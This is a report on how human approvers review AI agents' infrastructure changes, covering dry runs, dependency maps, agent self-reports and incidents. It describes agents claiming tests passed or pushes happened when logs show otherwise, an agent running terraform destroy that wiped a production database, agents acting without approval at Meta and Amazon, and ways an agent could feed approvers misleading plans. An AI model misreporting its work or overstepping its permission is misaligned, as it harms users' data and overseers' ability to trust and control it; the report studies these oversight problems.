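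An engineer can save the Terraform plan to a file and have Terraform apply it later. Otherwise Terraform computes a new plan at that point, and HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime may alter the result. This is a risk during an outage, when several people may be working on the same system.

The comparison covers only the objects that Terraform manages. The live system can come to differ from Terraform's files, a problem called drift. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) found through interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers often bypass Terraform during incidents, because a direct command is faster, and may never copy the change back into the files. Drift can also begin without anyone's intervention. According to *RIVA* (2026), a cloud provider's software sometimes creates a resource with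 missing or wrong settings and reports no error.

How a dry run handles drift depends on what changed. If an engineer raised the limit on a managed proxy by hand last week, today's plan would include a line restoring the old limit, which an attentive approver could catch. If the engineer instead created a second proxy by hand, Terraform would have no record of it, and the plan would omit it even if the proposed change would cut it off from the network. If Terraform's state were lost, the plan would list every resource for creation, including those that already exist.

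Kubernetes can preview a change against the live object instead of a separate record. When someone submits a change as a server-side dry run, the central server fills in default settings, applies the company's rules, merges the change with the existing object and checks that the result is valid. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a command that compares this object with the live one and prints only the differences. An approver can therefore see settings the agent didn't write, such as a default the server added. According to the Kubernetes documentation, some generated values, such as identifiers and creation times, will differ when the change runs for real.

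### What a dry run leaves out

In Kubernetes, a change begins when a new configuration is stored. Programs called controllers then start and stop software until the running system matches it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, documentation for a tool built on Kubernetes, notes that during a dry run, controllers do nothing, no software starts, and nothing contacts external systems. A change can therefore pass a dry run even if the new software would crash on starting.

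An approver may learn little about a restart from a dry run. The standard Kubernetes restart command writes the current time into a program's configuration, and a controller responds by replacing the running copies. A dry run of that edit would show one new line containing a timestamp, but not that about 300 payments will lose their connections, what order the copies will restart in, or how many shoppers will retry at once when the proxy returns.

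More elaborate rehearsals can also miss the effects of load. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) describes a database upgrade that went wrong after the team had checked in dry runs that the data was consistent and reads were fast enough. The team never replayed writes, so it had not tested how the new version would behave under its normal workload.

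A valid change can also destroy data. If an agent cuts the time a system keeps its records from 30 days to 7, a dry run shows the number changing but not that the system will delete 23 days of records once the change is live. A plan to delete a database is one line long whether the database holds test data or every order a shop has taken.

### Calculating the blast radius

Software can estimate how a change will affect other components by using a dependency map, a record of which services use which others. The computed blast radius is everything that depends on the changed component, directly or through other services.

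In a second online shop, a little larger than the one in the checkout outage, the orders, inventory and accounts services all use one connection proxy. Checkout uses orders and inventory, and an internal admin tool uses accounts. To find the blast radius of restarting the proxy, the software finds the services that use the proxy, then the services that use those, and so on until it finds nothing new.

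| | Full map | Map without the link from accounts to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Services that use the proxy | Orders, inventory, accounts | Orders, inventory |
| Services that use those services | Checkout, admin tool | Checkout |
| Blast radius | 5 services | 3 services |

One missing link hides two services, accounts and the admin tool. The map still records that the admin tool uses accounts, but the search never reaches accounts. If the map instead lacked the link from checkout to orders, the search would still find all five affected services, because it would reach checkout through inventory. So the share of links that a map records doesn't reliably predict how many affected services the search will find.

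The shorter list could change a careful approver's decision. Suppose each affected service adds twice as much harm to a wrong approval as a wrong rejection would cause in total. With five services, the approver should approve only if the proposal is at least 10/11, or 91%, likely to be right. With three, the threshold is 6/7, or 86%. An approver who thought the proposal 88% likely to be right would reject it with the full map but approve it with the incomplete one, which would look just as complete on the screen.

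### How complete the maps are

Services change too often for a hand-drawn map of their connections to stay accurate, so many companies build the map from traces, which are records of individual requests as they pass from service to service. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which software adds a link between two services whenever a trace shows one calling the other. This finds retries, fallbacks and background jobs that documentation may omit.

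Traces also have gaps. Each request carries an identifier that every service must pass on. If a service queues a task without the identifier, the task still runs, but any later calls appear to belong to no request. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, looked for such breaks at a major short-video platform. On one day in July 2025, they classified 673 of 1,133 services (59%) as having at least one.

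The share of missing links may be lower than 59%, because a service with one break may pass on the identifier everywhere else, and other traces may reveal the same link. The count may also be too high, since the search began with calls that merely looked detached. Of the 1,088 such calls that the researchers inspected, 15.6% had lost their identifier and 53.3% were background work or calls that engineers had deliberately detached. The figure does show that gaps can be common even at a company with extensive tracing. An AI agent that found and fixed breaks helped cut the share of affected calls from 20.1% to 8.6% over 112 days.

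Some services produce no traces. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) calls these blind spots. They include closed-source programs that a company cannot modify and new services that nobody has had time to set up for tracing. Data can also go missing after collection. *Complexity at Scale* (2025), an analysis of call records that the Chinese company Alibaba published, cites an earlier finding that missing data is very common in these records.

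Monitoring the operating system can reveal dependencies between services without modifying each service. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) tested this on 20 services and recovered the known map of 32 links from three minutes of traffic. But the researchers built the test system themselves and sent traffic to every service at a steady rate, so the results don't show whether the method finds rarely used links. These include backup routes that carry traffic only when something fails, which matter most during an outage.

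Tools that read source code could in principle find a route before anything uses it. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) identified 13 such tools, but the researchers could run only nine. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods for locating faults often assume that an up-to-date map is available. If an agent uses the same incomplete map to diagnose a fault and to estimate the blast radius, it may overlook the same service in both.

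### Predicting what will break

Even a complete map shows only what a change could affect. The admin tool, for example, might keep its own copy of the accounts data and run normally through a 20-second restart. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a map predicts which components will fail. They changed parts of small simulated systems of four to seven services, ran everything that depended on the changed part, and recorded what broke.

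Following the map's links to predict which components a change would break gave an F1 score of 0.43 on 90 test changes. A small language model that the researchers trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.57. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged components that broke) with recall (the share of broken components that the method flagged). A perfect score is 1, and a method with 43% on both would score 0.43.

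The map did better where it contained the relevant links, but the model caught more of the failures that spread through unrecorded links, which accounted for 35% of the broken components. In a separate comparison, following links found only 17% of what it should have when the map recorded just which component owned what. The fullest map also included imported code, calls between services, data formats and links visible only at run time, which raised this to 69%.

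Su and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better decisions. In 40 tasks, a program chose which services to protect before a change, and lost points for each service that broke and each precaution it took. It scored 0.69 using the map and 0.76 using the model's predictions. Testing every dependent service before the change scored 0.83 when the penalty for each test was low, and 0.78 when that penalty was doubled. When an operations team can try a repair on one copy of a service, the result may be more useful than any prediction.

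These figures may not apply directly to restarts. The researchers designed each change to pass the edited component's own tests, so they were looking for failures that are hard to foresee. A restart cuts off everything using the proxy at that moment, and this effect should be easier to predict from a good map.

The Royal Bank of Canada had asked people requesting a change to fill in a questionnaire about its risk. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026), a study of real changes at the bank, reports that the questionnaires identified only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. Requesters who understood the scoring could answer in ways that made a change look safer.

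The researchers replaced the questionnaire with a statistical model that used company records, including how many other applications depended on the one being changed and whether similar changes had caused incidents before. The model flagged 22 of the 35 incident-causing changes in a test set, or 63%. With 35 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 77%. The researchers do not report how many harmless changes the questionnaires flagged, so part of the improvement could come from the model flagging more changes overall.

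The model also flagged 18 of 168 other changes, so 55% of its warnings were correct. That share would be much lower in daily use, because the researchers had filled about a sixth of the test set with incident-causing changes. If one change in a thousand caused a major incident and the model still flagged the same percentages of incident-causing and other changes, only about one warning in 170 would be correct. An approver who saw so many "high risk" warnings on harmless changes would probably stop paying attention to them.

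### What agents write about their own work

An agent's explanation of its own proposal is much like a questionnaire filled in by the person who wants the change. The explanation can be wrong about the outage and about why the agent proposed the change. For example, an operations agent might propose a restart mainly because it found an old incident that a restart had fixed, but then write a paragraph about connection timeouts. An approver who checked the timeouts would find that they were real, but wouldn't learn that the proposal was based on a doubtful comparison with the old incident.

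*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites two 2023 studies which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. Researchers can test for this by changing something that influences a model's answer and checking whether its stated reasons mention the influence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examine how well an agent's text matches the actions it took, which is a more practical question.

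Researchers analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. Each session could leave three records: the plan the agent stated, a log of the actions it took, and the final report it wrote for the developer. The surrounding software recorded the log automatically, so the researchers could compare the plan and the report with a record the agent had not written.

On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the actions in the log. Any summary has to leave most things out, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. But a language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored an F1 of only 0.20. Reports were about as sparse when the developer later had to correct the agent's work as when nothing needed correcting, so a sparse report was a weak sign of a problem.

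Some agents also reported results that the log did not support. One reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command. An operations agent could report that it had ruled out slow queries when it had only searched the logs for the word "slow".

It is not clear how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had judged 66 of the 99 claims to be supported, but the hand check found only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's overall count. If a company has a second model verify an agent's explanations, that model may also accept too many unsupported claims.

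The agents' stated plans were also unreliable guides to what they did. In the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could compare a plan with the log, agents skipped an average of 28% of the planned steps. This was not necessarily a fault, because a good engineer also changes a plan after learning something new. Developers were no more likely to correct the work when an agent had departed from its plan.

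When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report matched the log well. The further it departed from the plan, however, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what had happened (a correlation of 0.55). The researchers caution that this does not show that the agents intended to mislead or that the reports were wrong about the results. But an agent might plan to check the longest-running query, get diverted, and then report to the approver as though it had followed the plan.

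All of these sessions involved coding agents, and 83% came from one product. The comparison also used broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so it could miss differences in detail. Still, the gap between plans and actions is a good reason to have engineers approve the exact command instead of a description of what the agent intends to do.

### Which errors each kind of content can catch

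The table below compares text the agent writes with content a tool computes from the exact action or the agent's log. The errors in the table could appear in a proposal to restart a proxy or change its settings.

| Error | Computed by a tool | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The command names the wrong proxy | Yes, a dry run lists the object it would change | Unlikely, as the text may name the proxy the agent meant |
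| The edit also deletes a backup server | Yes, if the tool manages that server | Only if the agent noticed |
| The agent never ran a check that it reports | Yes, from the log of its actions | No |
| The dependency map omits the accounts service | No | Possibly, if the agent saw accounts in the proxy's logs |
| Retries will overload the proxy when it returns | No | Possibly, as an unverified warning |
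| A slow query is the real cause | No | Possibly, if the text contains a step the approver knows to be false |

Computed content, such as dry-run output, is mainly useful for helping the approver see when a command won't do what the agent intends. It helps little if the agent intends the wrong action, because a dry run of a restart gives the same output whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

An approver can also spot problems by comparing the plan with the agent's explanation. A plan to delete a database may look routine to someone who does not know what the agent was trying to do, but it is alarming if the agent has said it will only remove a spare server. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the exact details approved fewer unsafe actions, which gives some support for showing the exact action as well as a description.

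This comparison works only if the agent does not control both sides of it. Terraform has an option to plan without first reading the live objects, and HashiCorp's documentation warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Another option limits the plan to selected objects and whatever they depend on. An agent could use either one to save time, or paste in a plan from ten minutes earlier, and the output would be genuine but misleading. A separate control layer could avoid this by doing the dry run itself, with fixed options, on the exact command awaiting approval.

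A separate layer would also solve a permissions problem. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can preview a restart through its own account can also carry one out without approval.

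## Reports from real incidents and deployed agents

A dry run protects a system only if someone reads its output before the real command runs. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted a live database while its user watched, and he later published what he saw at each step.

### A list that raised doubts and a reason that didn't

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. He told the story in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

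Grigorev had decided to manage the new site with the same Terraform setup as the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep them separate. He had also just changed computers and left Terraform's state, its record of the objects it manages, on the old one. With an empty record, Terraform started creating everything again.

The agent was running without permission checks, so it had already started work when Grigorev saw how many resources it was creating. He had expected five or six, and there were about a hundred. He stopped the agent, asked why, and learned about the empty record.

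He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just made, and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice the agent unpack the folder and load the old record, which described the whole course platform. When some duplicates were hard to delete individually, the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That command removes everything in Terraform's record.

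Grigorev thought that was logical and let it proceed. The command deleted the network, the servers' load balancers, and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored the data about 24 hours later.

| | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform's record | Empty | The course platform |
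| What Grigorev expected | Five or six new resources | Removal of the leftover duplicates |
| What he saw | About a hundred resources to create | A sentence about the tidier method |
| What he did not see | That the record was on his old computer | That the agent had loaded the old record |
| What he did | Stopped the agent | Let it continue |

The agent's reason was sensible as a general rule, since Terraform is usually the tidiest way to remove what it has created. But the reason would have sounded just as sensible if the record had contained only duplicates, so it could not help Grigorev tell whether the command was safe or disastrous.

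A list of planned deletions would have included the production database, because a dry run works from the recorded state, which by then described the live platform. Normally `terraform destroy` prints such a list and waits for someone to type "yes", but automatic approval skips the wait. The first list was wrong about what existed, but it still helped because it was much longer than Grigorev expected.

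Grigorev might still have misread a list of deletions. The duplicates came from the same files as the real platform, so a duplicate database and the real one could have had the same name in Terraform. A creation date or a count of stored records would have helped him tell them apart. The list would also not have shown the nightly backups, because Amazon made those and Terraform did not manage them. He learned only afterwards that deleting the database would also delete its backups.

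This is one person's account of his own mistake, and he did not publish a log of the session. His two versions differ on the agent's wording. In the interview, he remembered it calling one-by-one deletion "boring". There was also no formal approval step. Rootly's summary describes him as approving the command, but he says he saw it and didn't stop it, which takes even less effort than clicking Approve.

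The two moments also differed in ways besides what was on the screen. By the second, Grigorev was busy moving files, believed the cleanup was nearly finished, and had already told the agent to delete things. Any of these could explain why he was less alert, so the case is weak evidence that a concrete list helps more than a reason.

Grigorev now has the agent write a plan, reads it himself, and runs the commands by hand. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform cannot remove. In the interview, he argued that for anything serious, agents should have no access to the live system.

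### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

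The researchers studied 100 reports by hand to define categories of cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

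A user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the edit, and searched for the result. Saying that the command would change one word would have been shorter. The prompt also had an option to allow that editing command without further approval, though the command can change any file the agent can reach.

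Short commands can hide even more. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. An operations team would have the same problem with a request to run `restart_proxy.sh`.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews what happened to each file. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents that could see the effects noticed and undid them in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they remained on hold for the user to reject. Holding changes back gives people a better view of the effects than a prediction would, though these tests don't show that people would spot the mistake. The approach also works only for changes that can wait, which rules out a restart that cuts off payments as soon as it runs.

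### Why the reports give no error rate

People report an agent when something goes wrong or when they find a flaw. They have little reason to report a bad command that they noticed and rejected. The 31 reports therefore don't show that users miss 11% of bad actions, or that uninformative prompts cause 11% of the harm.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 31 reports described one harmful action that a user approved. The reports would be the same whether users had seen 100 harmful actions behind such prompts and rejected 69% of them, or had seen 31,000 and rejected 99.9%.

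The reports also can't show that prompts describing effects work better than prompts showing only commands, because that would require knowing how many harmful actions people saw with each kind. If nearly all prompts show only commands, nearly all failures will involve those prompts, even if describing effects works no better.

The counts show that these problems happen outside the laboratory. Automatic approval appeared in more than twice as many reports as uninformative prompts, which suggests that a display's wording is sometimes irrelevant. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of prompts they cannot interpret eventually turn them off.

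### What company accounts leave out

Few public accounts of other incidents record what the person saw. A case at Meta in March 2026 is a partial exception. The Information reported that an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data.

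The agent's post had a footer identifying it as automated. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations* cited this footer and the employee's reply as proof that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, and added that other checks would have prevented the problem. Such a label, like a confidence figure that never changes, does not help people decide which advice to doubt. The public accounts do not establish whether the post included what the employee most needed to know, which was who would gain access to the data.

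Amazon had a similar case the same month. After several outages of its shopping site, it stated that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer who saw a link to the wiki page and the date of its last edit might have questioned the advice. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the tool showed either. It attributed the size of the outage to systems that let one team's mistake spread too far.

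The number of Amazon incidents involving AI is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI.

An earlier outage, in December 2025, affected a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* adds that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" instead of fixing a specific bug. Amazon called this user error because an engineer had used a role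 with broader permissions than intended. Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro could delete the environment, but doesn't establish whether anyone saw a proposal to do so.

### Counting approvals in daily use

Companies that deploy agents could avoid missing denominators by counting every proposal. Some have published such counts, mostly for software development. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes AI agents that build software and suggest improvements to their own working methods. Of 88 suggestions, the human operator had applied 36, rejected none, and not yet decided on the other 52. The paper concludes that the operator approved and deferred proposals but did not filter them.

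Perhaps all 36 approved suggestions deserved approval, and the operator was leaving the bad ones in the queue. Deferral makes the counts hard to interpret, because a proposal left in the queue forever is effectively rejected. During an outage, delay also does harm.

Engineers at Meta were much more selective. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), an agent submitted nearly 1,600 code changes to fix failing tests over three months, and engineers merged 25.5% of them, about 400. Automated tests and a second language model had already screened out weak fixes. The low rate does not prove the engineers were good at catching errors, since they may also have rejected or ignored sound fixes.

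The highest approval rate comes from Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned them off. Interviewees were more willing to approve an action that matched what they had asked for. That is a reasonable rule, but it would not have helped Grigorev, because he had asked for a cleanup and the agent proposed one.

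A 93% approval rate could come from a careful reviewer or a careless one. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are right. A careful reviewer who approves 93, including all 90 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, has a correct rejection rate of 70%. A careless reviewer who approves 93 without reading them lets through about 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

### Studies with on-call engineers

Studies closer to incident response tend to measure speed or satisfaction. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that reads an incident's logs and ranks possible causes. When tested ten times on each of 11 past incidents, the system ranked the true cause in its top three in more than 90% of runs.

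The system computes its evidence before the language model writes anything. It separates log entries for failed requests from those for successful ones, and flags any value that appears in more than 1% of the failures and is over three times as common there as among the successes. In one incident, one version of the client software appeared in 26.5% of the error entries and in none of the successful ones. The report shows the engineer these figures and the matching log patterns.

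Huawei's operators consistently named this evidence as a main reason for adopting the system. Similarly, the security analysts started using their agent's reports once it added screenshots. But Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues do not report how often engineers accepted a wrong diagnosis with or without the evidence. A value can also be common among failures without causing them, as with the timeouts in the checkout outage.

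D'Antonio and Xie came close to recording what is needed. Their agent's instructions called for a root cause, a confidence of high, medium or low, supporting evidence, and recommended actions on each ticket, but they do not break down the engineers' decisions by confidence level. They report that engineers accepted most of the agent's suggested edits to the troubleshooting guides. They give one example of an error caught in review, a step to check a log file that did not exist. Engineers could review these document edits after the incident was over.

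Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents and that experts verify the right repair for a sample of incidents. Google could probably match those verified repairs to engineers' decisions on the agent's proposals and calculate how often engineers approve correct proposals and reject wrong ones. The paper instead reports that, in a randomised comparison, showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis with steps for verifying it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Engineers could save that time by finding the cause sooner, or partly by checking less.

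### What the field adds to the laboratory results

Everyone in the experiments had to make a decision, but many people who use agents in the field have turned on automatic approval. Suppose that half of an agent's wrong actions run under automatic approval and that people who see a prompt behave like the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Replacing the short description with the statement of consequence would cut approvals of the wrong actions that people review from 55% to 24%, but the share of all wrong actions that go ahead would fall only from about 78% to 62%.

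If the extra effort of reading the better screen led more users to turn on automatic approval, some of the remaining benefit would disappear. An experiment with 12 decisions per person cannot detect this, but a company could see it in its own settings within a few months.

Field cases also show that the facts behind an approval can change after it is given. Grigorev had agreed to a cleanup of duplicates, and then the agent changed the method and the record it was working from. Most experiments present each proposal as a fresh decision with fixed facts, but an engineer who has followed an agent for an hour may judge its next step by what was true twenty minutes earlier.

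Grigorev knew his own system well enough to see that a hundred new resources made no sense. Volunteers in laboratory studies have no such expectations about an invented company they are seeing for the first time, so these studies may underestimate how much a plain list of effects helps an experienced engineer. Neither this incident nor more reports like it can settle whether they do.
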